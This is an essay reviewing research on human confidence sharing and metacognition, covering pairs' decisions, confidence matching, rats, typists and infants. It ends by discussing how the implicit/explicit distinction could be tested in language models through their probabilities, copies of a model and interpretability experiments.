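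Following the more confident partner helps only if confident people tend to be right. Asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia, someone who picks Sydney may be more confident than someone who picks Canberra. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) describe work by Koriat showing that pairs rely on confidence even when it misleads them, and that pairs then do worse than individuals. They add that two earlier studies found no gain in accuracy when pairs answered general knowledge questions, possibly because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on those questions.

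### A shared scale

The model also assumes that Anna and Ben mean the same thing by the same report. For his doctoral thesis, *On Confidence in Individual and Group Decision-Making*, Bang (2015) asked 154 people online how likely they would be to be right when they used certain phrases. The average estimates rose in a sensible order, from "not so sure" through "pretty sure" and "sure" to "absolutely sure", but people differed a great deal over the probability that each phrase stood for. Comparing confidence is harder when partners choose different words. *Investigating conversational dynamics* (2015) gives the example of one person who is "almost sure" that they should go for option 2 while the other says "I think it could be option 1".

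Bang illustrates the cost with two football referees who disagree about whether the ball crossed the line. One of them tends to sound confident, so his opinion prevails, although on this occasion he is less likely to be right. The same thing can happen to Anna and Ben. Suppose Ben exaggerates every report by a factor *k*, so that the pair goes by *x*₁/σ₁ + *k* × *x*₂/σ₂. The earlier calculation then gives a sensitivity of

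(*s*₁ + *k* × *s*₂)/√(1 + *k*²).

If both have a sensitivity of 3 and Ben doubles his confidence, the pair's sensitivity drops from 4.24 to 4.02, still well above the 3 that either has alone. If Ben's sensitivity is 2 and his partner's is still 3, doubling his confidence lowers the pair's from 3.54 to 3.13, which removes most of the benefit of deciding together. If Ben's is 1, the pair's falls from 2.83 to 2.24.

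By the same formula, if Ben has a sensitivity of 1 and halves his reported confidence, the pair reaches 3.13, which is better than Anna alone and close to the ceiling of 3.16. If he cuts it to a third, the pair reaches the ceiling exactly. So a much weaker partner should sound less sure than his own evidence warrants, because honestly reporting his probability of being right is less useful to the pair. But he has to know how much weaker he is to do this.

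Partners could develop a common vocabulary by talking. In *Coming to Terms*, Fusaroli and colleagues (2012) studied pairs who cooperated through conversation on a perceptual task. Partners readily picked up each other's ways of speaking, but this general imitation didn't improve their joint performance. Adopting the same vocabulary for the task, however, correlated strongly with better performance. Blanchard and colleagues describe that vocabulary as the language in which the partners expressed confidence. The causation may partly run the other way, since pairs who work well together may also find common terms more easily.

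### Matching each other's confidence

Learning what a partner means by expressions of confidence is slow. To find out how often Ben is right when he says "pretty sure", Anna would have to remember many such occasions, and Ben may be changing how he speaks to her at the same time. Bang proposes that people take a shortcut he calls confidence matching, in which they report high and low confidence about as often as their partner does.

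He tested this with the same contrast task but without conversation. Thirty pairs of male students in Tehran did 160 trials alone and 160 together, choosing a display and rating their confidence from 1 to 6. When they worked together, the computer showed them both responses and took the more confident one as the pair's answer, or picked at random if the ratings were equal. It then told them who had been right. The participants were told to make the joint answer as accurate as possible, and could influence it only through their ratings.

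Partners' average confidence ratings were closer together when they worked as a pair. After controlling for each person's accuracy, the correlation between partners' average confidence was 0.69 in the joint condition and 0.28 when they worked alone. In the joint condition only, a participant's rating also followed the partner's rating on the previous trial. The partners hadn't become more alike in skill, since the gap in their accuracy was slightly larger when they worked together. Two further experiments in Oxford, each with 15 pairs and 384 joint trials, produced the same pattern, even when participants used a continuous scale instead of six steps.

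Matching works well if the partners are equally good, because people who are right equally often should be equally confident on average. If they aren't, matching makes the same rating stand for different probabilities. Bang fitted a model to the 60 pairs to calculate how accurate each could have been with better rating habits. The more accurate members were slightly more confident than their partners, but the gap in confidence didn't grow with the gap in skill as it should have. The more similar the partners' skill, the closer they came to their best possible accuracy (a correlation of 0.68). Rating habits also mattered more for unequal pairs. The best and worst habits differed by about 10 percentage points in joint accuracy for the most dissimilar partners, compared with about 5 for the most similar.

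Bang considers matching a reasonable strategy when people are poor judges of who is better, because a person who tried to correct for a difference in skill might correct in the wrong direction. This also explains why people don't use the trick from the previous section, in which the weaker partner understates his confidence, since it helps only if the weaker partner is the one who does it.

People who can talk don't seem to depend as much on matching each other's confidence. Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general knowledge questions alone, after seeing their partner's answer and confidence rating on a screen, or after discussing the question. Partners' confidence converged quickly with or without discussion. Discussion led to the highest accuracy, but convergence predicted gains in accuracy only when partners couldn't talk. Partners who talk can ask each other for reasons,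 which can show them that the more confident answer is wrong.

### Private and public confidence

If Anna reports more confidence with one partner than with another, she may be surer, or she may only be reporting the same certainty differently. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung tried to separate the two in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*. They ran two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, who decided which of two images had more dots, or in some sessions which was redder, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Participants worked with two computer programs presented as partners. Both programs were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%.

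The experimenters used whether people chose to look again as a sign of their private confidence. On a third of the trials, participants didn't see a partner's answer but could view an easier version of the images before making a final decision. The only penalty for looking again was the extra time. Someone who is privately sure should tend to decline, whatever confidence she has just reported.

The task had two versions. In the joint version, the more confident answer became the pair's answer, participants learned after each trial who had been right, and they earned money according to the pair's accuracy. In the individual version, they saw their partner's answers and confidence ratings but made no joint decisions and got no feedback. Their pay depended on their own accuracy and on how well their ratings matched it. In this version, a partner's high confidence might be a real clue that the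 task was easy.

Participants' reported confidence moved towards their partner's in both versions. It was about 7.5 points higher with the confident partner than with the cautious one in the joint version, and about 5 points higher in the individual version. The partner's manner affected reported confidence at least as much as being correct did, since participants were only about 5 points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

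Participants' choices about whether to take a second look suggest that the joint version mostly changed the confidence they reported rather than the confidence they felt. At the same level of reported confidence, those working with the cautious partner declined a second look more often than those working with the confident one. They were surer than they reported when the partner was cautious, and less sure than they reported when he was confident. In the individual version, participants who gave the same rating took a second look about equally often whichever partner they had, as expected if their private confidence had changed too.

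The evidence for that last point is weaker. In the individual version, participants looked again more often with the cautious partner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant in either experiment. Second looks are also a rough measure, since some participants took almost every one offered and others hardly any, and impatience or curiosity could affect the choice as much as doubt. The shift in the joint version is better supported, because the partner affected the relation between ratings and second looks in both experiments.

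Brain imaging offers some further support for a separate reporting stage. In their earlier review, Friedemann and colleagues associate areas towards the back and middle of the prefrontal cortex with monitoring uncertainty across many tasks. They link areas further forward and to the side to subjective confidence reports, citing work by Bang and colleagues from 2020 on the lateral frontal pole, and suggest that these areas may allow people to use their confidence more flexibly. Results from magnetic stimulation only partly support this distinction. Stimulating the rear areas lowered people's reported confidence overall, while stimulating the front areas changed how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The review adds that researchers have yet to replicate this division between areas fully, and that no single region appears in every study.

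### Confidence as a bid for influence

In the joint version of that experiment, adjusting one's ratings served both partners. If Anna is right 80% of the time and reports about 70%, while her equally accurate partner always reports about 92%, her opinion will almost never count, and the pair will rely on her partner's judgment alone. If she raises her ratings, the pair can use both partners' judgments again. Her reported confidence then no longer matches her private confidence, but she hasn't deceived anyone to her own advantage.

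The same ability lets a person exaggerate for selfish reasons. Suppose Ben cares more about getting his way than about being right. If the more confident answer wins, he can report a 6 every time and get his way on every disagreement except those where Anna also reports a 6. If Anna does the same, every disagreement ends in a tie and is settled by chance. Two people who each have a sensitivity of 3, and could have reached 4.24 together, then reach only 3.

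Bang looked for such an arms race, which he and others call confidence escalation, in his own experiment and didn't find it. The average confidence rating was 2.94 when people worked together and 3.00 when they worked alone. But his participants were told to maximise the accuracy of the joint answer, so exaggerating would only have harmed them. In most disagreements outside the laboratory, people have other aims too. A person may want her proposal adopted because it is hers, or may want others to think her competent.

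Friedemann and colleagues cite studies of advice in which the adviser's confidence was the best predictor of how much influence the advice had. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* likewise cites evidence that confident members often dominate group discussions, and that deciding together adds more errors for pairs of overconfident people than for other pairs. Matching confidence doesn't reliably correct these problems. Blanchard and colleagues report that the less confident partner usually raises their confidence by more than the other lowers theirs, so pairs can end up more confident than their members were without being more accurate.

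If explicit confidence evolved so that people could pool information, as Shea and colleagues claim, something must have kept the reports honest enough to be worth listening to, because a speaker who gains from being believed has a reason to overstate. Partners with a common goal have less reason to do so. Listeners can also keep track, and Friedemann and colleagues cite evidence that people notice whether someone's confidence matches their accuracy. Listeners will soon ignore someone who is always sure and usually wrong.

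This check works only if people find out who was right. In the fourth version of Bahrami and colleagues' experiment, pairs benefited from each other's confidence without ever learning the correct answers. A bluffer would not have been found out, but participants had no evident reason to bluff. The experiment shows that people can pool their confidence when they want the same thing, but not whether the ability to report confidence arose for that purpose or for winning arguments, since either origin would have equipped them for the task.

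## Is explicit confidence only for communication?

Shea and colleagues propose that implicit metacognition can guide a single mind without any report, and experiments on rats and typists suggest that this is true. They also propose that explicit metacognition exists for sharing confidence, and that any use to the person herself is a later by-product. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because people also seem to act on their confidence when they are alone.

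### Control without report

Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence*, trained rats to sort odours into two categories. Some odours clearly belonged to one category, while others lay close to the boundary. In one version of the task the reward came after a delay, and the rats were willing to wait longer when their confidence should have been high.

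To work out when confidence should be high, Kepecs and colleagues used standard models of decision-making. A simple one works like the model of Anna and Ben judging contrast. The odour's distance from the boundary replaces the difference in contrast, and the distance the rat's brain registers gives its confidence. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 1 unit. The rat then judges an odour 0.5 units from the boundary correctly 69% of the time, and an odour 2 units away correctly 98% of the time. When the rat is right, the registered distance averages 1.01 for the hard odour and 2.06 for the easy one. When it is wrong, the average is 0.64 for the hard odour and 0.37 for the easy one, because noise rarely shifts the registered position of an easy odour far past the boundary.

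So a rat that relies on this signal should be least sure when it gets an easy odour wrong. A rat that had only learned how often each odour leads to a reward would be equally sure after right and wrong choices about the same odour. Kepecs and colleagues recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes. Many of these neurons fired as the confidence models predicted, a pattern that learned associations between odours and rewards couldn't readily explain.

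Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, temporarily inactivated the same area in rats. The animals chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer properly reflected their confidence. Rats therefore need this area to act on their confidence, but not to make the decision itself.

People can provide a clearer test than rats, since an experimenter can ask them what they noticed. In a 2010 study of skilled typists by Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, the computer secretly corrected some of the typists' mistakes on the screen and inserted mistakes into words they had typed correctly. When asked, the typists tended to take credit for the corrected words and accept blame for the inserted mistakes. But their typing slowed after mistakes they had really made, including those the computer had hidden from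 them, and not after the inserted ones. The process that slows the fingers evidently monitors the keystrokes, while the typists' reports depend on what they see on the screen.

Shea and colleagues add the case of a neurological patient who adapted her behaviour to the difficulty of a task although she had no conscious feeling of effort. Not every unconscious adjustment is metacognitive. Heyes and colleagues mention that when an unseen force pushes a person's hand slightly off course, she corrects the movement without noticing. The correction requires only the positions of the hand and the target, not information about the reliability of any cognitive process. The typists' slowing is a better example of implicit metacognition because it depends on their having made an error.

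### Could it be simple reinforcement learning?

Animals repeat actions that have brought them rewards, a process known as reinforcement learning. Sceptics such as Mike Le Pelley argue that simple reinforcement learning explains why animals seem to know when they are unsure. If they mean that animals learn which stimuli lead to poor rewards, the recordings from rats are evidence against this. But an animal could also learn to associate rewards with signals inside its own brain.

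In the moving-dots task, monkeys judge which way the dots are moving and can sometimes take a small guaranteed reward instead. If that reward were 70% as large as the reward for a correct answer, a monkey would earn more on average by taking it whenever its chance of being right was below 70%. If the monkey were right 55% of the time when its internal evidence was weak, 75% when it was moderate and 95% when it was strong, it would learn by trial and error to take the guaranteed reward only after weak evidence. It would need no concept of being right or wrong, and no idea that the evidence was its own.

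Artificial neural networks can learn the task. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* describes a network trained to maximise reward. The researchers couldn't train it by showing it the correct responses, because the best choice on each trial depends on how reliable the network's own evidence is. *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes another trained network that, like the monkeys, chose the guaranteed reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. These results show that the monkeys' choices alone don't prove introspection.

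Shea and colleagues concede most of this. They say simple reinforcement learning could produce implicit metacognition, which they regard as undemanding, and they admit that even the most compelling animal experiments don't rule out an automatic response to an internal signal. This weakens their theory very little, because they define a metacognitive representation as a signal about reliability that steers behaviour, however the animal came to use it. The concession even helps them, since they want to deny that animals have explicit metacognition.

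But the signal in the rat's brain might represent expected reward rather than reliability. If a right choice always earns the same amount and a wrong one earns nothing, expected reward is confidence multiplied by that amount, so the two rise and fall together. Waiting can also reflect reward even when nothing about perception is uncertain. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, both species spent longer responding for a reward after choosing the option they had learned from experience paid more often.

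Masset, Ott and colleagues, in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, found neurons in rats whose activity reflected confidence in the same way whether the rat had judged an odour or a sound. Neurons that track expected reward should also respond the same way in both cases, so telling the two apart requires varying the size of the reward separately from the difficulty of the decision. The typists' slowing doesn't have this problem, because no reward depended on it, and it remains the clearest case of monitoring and control that people can't fully report.

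This kind of control, which the philosopher Joëlle Proust calls procedural metacognition, may still involve computation beyond the original decision. Heyes and colleagues distinguish first-order confidence, which comes entirely from the state that produced the decision, from second-order confidence, which a separate system computes from that state and other information. Inactivating prefrontal areas in rodents and monkeys can change how well their confidence tracks their accuracy without changing the accuracy itself, which suggests a second-order computation. Heyes and colleagues add that even this computation could be automatic and learned through rewards. So a separate system for confidence doesn't amount to explicit metacognition.

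### Taking a second look

If explicit confidence serves the person who has it, it should affect what she does even when she isn't communicating it to anyone. This is hard to test because confidence and accuracy usually go together. A student who rereads a hard chapter may be responding to its difficulty, whether or not she feels unsure. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, therefore looked for conditions in which people were equally accurate but not equally confident.

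Desender, Boldt and Yeung asked participants to judge the average colour of a display. The task is harder when the average is closer to the boundary between the two possible answers, or when the individual colours are more widely scattered around the average. In the simplest model, accuracy depends on the strength of the evidence divided by its spread, so a strength of 1 with a spread of 1 and a strength of 2 with a spread of 2 both give the right answer 84% of the time. An ideal judge would be equally confident in the two cases, but participants were less confident when the evidence was variable than when it was weak, even when the two conditions were equally difficult.

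The experimenters then let 20 people ask for more information before answering. Participants did so more often in the condition with lower confidence, despite the matched accuracy. A preregistered replication with 50 people and more levels of difficulty gave the same result. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan for it before collecting the data, which prevents them from adjusting the analysis afterwards.)

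Desender and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, tested whether confidence helps predict how often people choose to see a display again, beyond four other measures that differed between conditions: average colour, scatter, response time and accuracy. Adding confidence improved the prediction, and people looked again less often when they were more confident (coefficient −0.08, *p* = 0.003). Once confidence was included, none of the other four had a statistically significant effect, though response time and scatter came close.

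This is good evidence that confidence guides an individual's choices, but not that explicit confidence does. The confidence ratings came from trials in which participants couldn't look again, so the analysis relates average confidence to how often people took second looks, not a particular feeling of doubt to a particular choice. More importantly, the same implicit signal could both prompt people to look again and feed into their ratings. Their conscious doubt might then have no more influence on the choice than the typists' reports have on their fingers. One possible test is to add mental load. If that weakened the link between confidence and looking again, it would suggest that explicit confidence is involved.

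Slower, more deliberate choices are harder to explain as automatic. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* describes a task in which people judged which of two flickering boxes had more dots and rated their confidence. They could then give up some points to see clearer evidence, and the number of points required varied. More dogmatic people searched for less information when they were uncertain. Weighing a changing number of points against one's doubt looks like a use of explicit confidence, though learned habits could still account for part of it.

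*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* examines an even slower process. Participants considered scenarios about diseases and could ask for more information before making a diagnosis. Those who had received a little teaching asked 15 percentage points less often than those who had received none, and 22 points less often than those who had received a lot, which the paper connects with overconfidence. It is hard to see how someone could judge by reflex whether she knows enough about a disease. However, the teaching also changed what participants knew, so the comparison isolates confidence less cleanly than Desender, Boldt and Yeung's experiment does.

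*Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* cites several studies in which people with low confidence sought more information regardless of their initial accuracy. It adds that little research has directly addressed whether chronic underconfidence leads people to search too much, and overconfidence too little.

People can also use private doubt to decide when to ask for advice. *Confidence, advice seeking and changes of mind in decision making*, by Pescetelli, Hauperich and Yeung, examines how people choose and use advice depending on their confidence in a perceptual decision. Someone who asks for advice because she is unsure benefits from sensing how confident she is, even if she never mentions it, and her adviser needs to know only the question. This use of confidence is social, but it does not involve sharing confidence in Shea and colleagues'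 sense.

### Is a bet better than a report?

If implicit metacognition is for controlling one's own behaviour and explicit metacognition is for talking to others, people might judge themselves more accurately through their actions than through their reports. Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency*, derived this prediction and tested it online with 204 people in Japan.

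Participants heard a sequence of seven tones, waited three seconds, heard another sequence and judged whether the two matched. Before the second sequence, 100 participants said whether they remembered the first, and the other 104 bet on whether their answer would be right. The safe bet earned one point for a right answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, while the risky bet earned two points or lost one. The points had no monetary value. After answering, everyone rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

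The two groups were equally accurate, at about 70% on easy trials and 60% on hard ones. But the bets had higher metacognitive efficiency than the statements about memory, meaning they separated right answers from wrong ones better after correcting for skill. Nagamura and colleagues suggest that putting a belief into words adds a step at which errors can enter. They also consider that the prospect of losing points may have made people judge themselves more carefully.

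A person who only wanted to maximise her score would never have a reason to prefer the safe bet, so we could learn nothing about her memory from her bets. If her chance of being right is *p*, the safe bet earns *p* points on average and the risky bet earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. The risky bet is better whenever *p* is above ½, and even someone guessing blindly on this task is right half the time. The bets were informative because people varied them anyway. The experimenters had told participants not to stick with a single option, and some may have disliked losing points.

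The bets were also probably not implicit in Shea and colleagues' sense, since someone choosing a bet may consciously ask herself how well she remembers the tones. The two groups got different feedback, too, since bettors saw the points they had won or lost while the others saw only whether they had been right. The experiment is best understood as a comparison of two instructions. It suggests that people monitor themselves better when they have something to decide, but it doesn't show that a separate, implicit system did the monitoring. Betting even made the five-point ratings that followed more efficient, and those ratings were as explicit as the other group's responses.

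### Learning from others to know oneself

By 2020, Heyes and colleagues had moderated the position they took in the 2014 article. They list private uses of explicit metacognition alongside social ones and don't say which came first. For example, people who notice that a task is straining their memory can write notes or count on their fingers. Heyes and colleagues also cite a study in which people who were overconfident about their knowledge of information security were more likely to take risks online.

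The new paper focuses on where explicit metacognition comes from. Heyes and colleagues argue that it is learned culturally, and suggest with less confidence that cultural selection has also shaped it. They compare it with reading, which teachers build from abilities that evolved for other purposes. They call learning cultural when what a person acquires through social interaction resembles, and depends on, what someone else already knows. Cultural selection occurs if more useful versions of a skill spread because more people learn them, whether or not anyone understands why they are useful.

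People may have to learn which feelings concern their own thinking. In an experiment cited by Heyes and colleagues, briefly flashing a disgusted face slightly changed people's confidence in an unrelated perceptual decision. Heyes and colleagues suggest that adults help children tell such feelings apart by naming them. In peek-a-boo, for example, a child is alternately certain and uncertain where the adult's face is and hears different words for each state, although the face's appearance and disappearance are both surprising. This is a plausible interpretation of the game, not an experimental result.

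There is better evidence that people learn what these feelings mean. People usually judge statements that are easy to process as more likely to be true. But when experimenters made true statements hard to read and false ones easy to read, participants began to treat ease as a sign that a statement was false. Instructions such as "when it's easy, it's often wrong" can have a similar effect. Heyes and colleagues point out that schoolchildren learn this rule for multiple-choice tests, where a question that seems too easy may contain a trap.

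A child who applies the rule in an exam works alone, using her feeling of ease to control her reading. But she learned from a teacher how to interpret that feeling, and Shea and colleagues would count the teaching as supra-personal control spread over time. The benefit is still private, and consists of better answers rather than better cooperation.

Finally, people learn how to express confidence, and few would doubt that culture matters there. Heyes and colleagues therefore question reports that women are less confident than men, or that finance professionals are more confident than other people, because such groups may differ only in how they express confidence. The earlier experiments on confidence matching show that this is a serious possibility, since people shifted their ratings toward a partner's without always becoming surer.

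### Schools, cultures, infants and twins

The strongest support for cultural learning comes from schools in the United States and Europe. When teachers teach pupils to set goals, question themselves and interpret a feeling of difficulty, the pupils learn more from texts and in mathematics. According to Heyes and colleagues, they also get better at judging their own performance. This shows that people can improve one another's explicit metacognition, and that the improvement helps the learner. It doesn't show that explicit metacognition depends on teaching, because teaching can also improve abilities that people would have without it.

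Laboratory training gives more mixed results. Heyes and colleagues rely on an experiment by Carpenter and colleagues in which feedback on confidence in a perceptual task also improved confidence judgements about memory, which would suggest that people had learned a general skill. However, Nagamura and colleagues report that Rouy and colleagues repeated the training in 2022 with better control over incentives and rating scales, and found no genuine improvement. In another study, people randomly assigned to mindfulness meditation later judged their memories more accurately than people assigned to advice on nutrition. But Heyes and colleagues also cite Schmidt and colleagues, who found that meditation focused on the body impairs metacognitive efficiency.

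Cultures differ in how much confidence people report. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Heyes and colleagues argue that this isn't only a difference in manners, citing brain imaging in which an area associated with metacognition is more active in Westerners when they assess themselves. But that activity could reflect many things other than confidence. More importantly, the cultural differences are in the average level of confidence. What matters most for control is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, and Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparable research on whether cultures differ in this ability.

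The evidence for heritability has the same gap. Twin studies indicate that genes contribute to how confident people tend to be, but Heyes and colleagues found no twin studies of how well people's confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their errors. They also note that a genetic contribution wouldn't rule out cultural learning. A child might inherit a tendency to pay close attention to other people and then learn more about her own mind from them.

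Evidence from infants is a more direct challenge. In 2016, Louise Goupil and colleagues had 20-month-olds remember where an adult had hidden a toy. Some could ask a parent for help by looking at them, and they did so selectively, which helped them avoid mistakes. Goupil and colleagues conclude that explicit metacognition develops earlier than psychologists had thought. Goupil and Sid Kouider also found that 12- and 18-month-olds persisted longer with right choices than with wrong ones, as the rats did.

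Heyes and colleagues accept that infants may inherit a core capacity for metacognition, but they think it is implicit and forms a basis for what children learn later. That is a fair reading of the persistence result. Asking for help is harder to classify. An internal signal might make an infant turn to her parent as automatically as it makes a rat give up waiting, especially if turning to a parent has often brought help. If the infants did represent their uncertainty explicitly, the experiment would count against the claim that explicit metacognition requires much instruction. But it would support the original idea that communication is an early use of explicit metacognition, since the infants showed their uncertainty to someone.

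### How much of the functional claim survives?

Shea and colleagues' modest claim, that explicit metacognition plays a role when people coordinate, is well supported. Under the right conditions, pairs who can talk outperform the better of their two members, and sharing confidence is a plausible reason. The evidence from individuals doesn't count against this claim, because a process can have more than one function.

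Frith's earlier suggestion that social interaction might be the only function of explicit metacognition is much harder to defend. The most persuasive evidence against it is that pupils learn more after being taught to monitor themselves. The experiments on second looks are further evidence, but they can't rule out that an implicit signal produces the effect and conscious confidence merely accompanies it.

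The bolder claim that explicit metacognition evolved for coordination is neither confirmed nor refuted, and cultural selection makes it harder to test. If genes were responsible, one could at least look for early and uniform development. If people learn ways of thinking from one another, a habit such as doubting easy answers could spread because it helps groups decide, or because pupils who have it pass their exams and others imitate them. Heyes and colleagues propose checking whether people with better metacognition are also better at teaching it, which cultural selection would require. A positive result would support cultural selection but would not show which of these benefits drove it. None of this evidence bears on the more radical claim that slow, conscious thought as a whole evolved to broadcast confidence.

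A narrower version of the 2014 idea fits the findings better. An implicit signal can change how fast a typist types or how long a rat waits. Explicit metacognition also lets people, unlike rats, describe feelings such as ease, question them and learn from a teacher when they are misleading. People may then use that advice entirely for themselves.

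## How could the distinction be tested in a language model?

Researchers don't agree on what metacognition in a language model would be. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs* that many papers use the word to mean only that a model reviews and revises its answer. Other papers use it for the ability to judge one's own competence from internal representations, or require evidence that a model changes its strategy when the task changes. The 2014 definition is stricter than most of these because it requires both a signal about the reliability of the model's own processing and the use of that signal for control.

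### When does a model's uncertainty count as metacognition?

Suppose a model answers two multiple-choice questions. It gives option B a probability of 0.80 on the first and 0.30 on the second, where the other three options are close behind. The software picks B both times. The spread of the probabilities indicates how far to trust each answer, but that alone isn't metacognition. An experimenter who reads off these probabilities is in the same position as a scientist recording from the neurons that represent a line's length.

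If the software picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the second question will get different answers on different occasions. That isn't control either, because the variation by itself doesn't make the model respond to its uncertainty, just as an unsteady archer's scattered arrows don't make her step closer to the target.

Suppose a user pastes in an article that gives a different date for a battle from the one the model learned in training. The model might follow the article when its recall is shaky and keep its own date when its recall is firm. If an internal signal of that shakiness causes this behavior, the model meets the definition, even if it writes nothing about confidence. This is the closest equivalent in a model to weighting sight against touch. The comparison isn't exact, because the same layers both read the article and recall the date, so it may be hard to tell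 which process the signal describes.

A company could also write a program that reads the model's probabilities and runs a web search whenever the top answer's probability is below 60%. The signal then controls the search, but the program uses it rather than the model, so only the model and the program together meet the definition.

In the standard design, a model can't use its final probabilities later in the conversation. When it computes a new token, each layer can use attention to draw on what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. The probabilities are computed after the last layer, so later computation can reach only the token the software picked and the activations that led to the probabilities. Log-probability confidence is therefore at best indirect evidence of a signal the model could use later, and researchers have to look for the signal itself in the activations.

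### Where does one agent end?

The 2014 argument depends on who has access to which signals, since Ben needs to report his confidence only because Anna has no access to it. To apply the argument to a language model, we have to decide what corresponds to one person's mind.

Within one conversation, a language model has better access to its earlier internal states than a person does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that attention can retrieve internal representations from anywhere earlier in the text, while human working memory holds little and fades within seconds. If the model was unsure of a date in its first reply, activations that carry this uncertainty are still available twenty replies later. By the reasoning of Shea and colleagues, the model therefore doesn't need to report its uncertainty to itself.

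A new conversation starts without the activations from the old one. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) add that a conversation leaves the model's long-term connections unchanged. Anna remembers on Tuesday some of what she doubted on Monday, but a model has information about an earlier conversation only if someone supplies it as text.

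The same is true of copies of a model working together. Suppose one copy reads a contract and another reads the emails about it. The second can't access the first one's activations, though both are the same network. If the first writes "I'm 60% sure that clause 9 allows cancellation", that statement serves the same purpose as a report to another person. The 2014 argument needs a test based on access, and by that test the copies are two agents. They would still need reports even if we counted them as one agent because of their shared training. Engineers could remove that need by letting copies pass activations to each other directly.

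Copies have some advantages over Anna and Ben. They are equally able, and they learned the same vocabulary, so "pretty sure" should mean about the same in both. Even if both exaggerate, they can still tell which of them is surer. But the gain from following the surer partner also depends on the partners making different mistakes, and copies that read the same material will tend to make the same ones. If each has sensitivity *s* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the pair's sensitivity is

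*s* × √(2/(1 + *r*)).

With *s* = 3 and independent errors, this gives 4.24, as it did for two people. With errors correlated at *r* = 0.8, it gives only 3.16. Sharing confidence reports should therefore help copies most when each has seen something the other hasn't.

A long conversation can also split into two agents when software replaces the earlier part with a summary to save space. The activations behind the earlier replies are then lost, and if the summary gives the date of the battle without the doubt about it, the doubt is lost too.

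### Words that the model reads back

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for all the tokens that follow, so a sentence addressed to the user is also input to the model. Shea and colleagues allow something similar in people, whose verbal accounts of their own thinking can change how their automatic processes work. That usually takes time and repetition, whereas in a model it happens with the next word.

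Writing can also let a model do computation that it couldn't do silently. A model has a fixed number of layers to compute each token, so to think for longer it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by suppressing many of the representations that the model used for silent reasoning. Its scores on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. If the model writes "I'm not sure about this sum" among those steps, the sentence may lead it to redo the sum. The sentence would then serve control, even if the model learned the phrase from messages that people wrote to each other.

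Another of their experiments shows how strongly the words already in a model's reply can influence what it says next. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, to choose between two goals that reasonable people rank differently, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. Then they started its reply with the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" became prominent among its internal representations, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. When the words they supplied were factually wrong, it argued for them only 3% of the time and otherwise mostly corrected itself or stopped.

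A confidence statement could fall on either side of this divide. If an experimenter changes "I'm 60% sure" to "I'm 95% sure" in the model's reply, the model might skip a check it would otherwise have made, or it might still check because of its internal signal. The words and the internal signal are hard to separate in people, because an experimenter can't easily replace what someone has just said without her noticing.

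### Learning the words first

On the 2014 account, people had implicit control before they could report their confidence, whereas a language model starts with the words for reporting it. Before assistant training, it learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing, which includes many expressions of the writers' own doubts. To predict what follows "I think the treaty was signed in", the model has to estimate how much the writer knows.

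Such a model, known as a base model, may also develop signals about its own reliability. If 70% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with "Lisbon", the model predicts best by giving "Lisbon" a probability of 70%, so training rewards probabilities that reflect what it can and can't predict. But this training doesn't require the model's use of the phrase "I'm not sure" to match its own uncertainty.

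Steyvers and Peters suggest that models may not form a separate evaluation of their own processing unless prompted. They also cite evidence that models are worse than people at separating a speaker's beliefs from their own when interpreting uncertain statements. Both would make sense if a model learned how people express doubt before it had any reason to apply those words to itself.

Later training, which teaches the model to answer as an assistant, could make the connection. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model, before and after this training, a message in which a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that the pain is gone. At that point in the message, the trained model represented "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the base model represented "pain", "now" and "feels". The trained model was assessing the message from the assistant's point of view. If it also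 came to assess its own uncertainty from that point of view, "I'm not sure" could come to mean what it means when a person says it.

### What could "explicit" mean in a model?

Stated confidence is explicit in the everyday sense that anyone can read it. The 2014 definition also requires the underlying representation to be available for reasoning and memory. The work on "verbalizable representations" offers a way to look for something similar in a model.

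Gurnee and colleagues started from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. For each token in a model's vocabulary, they computed the direction in the model's activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any moment. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, and it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. They take no position on whether a model has experiences.

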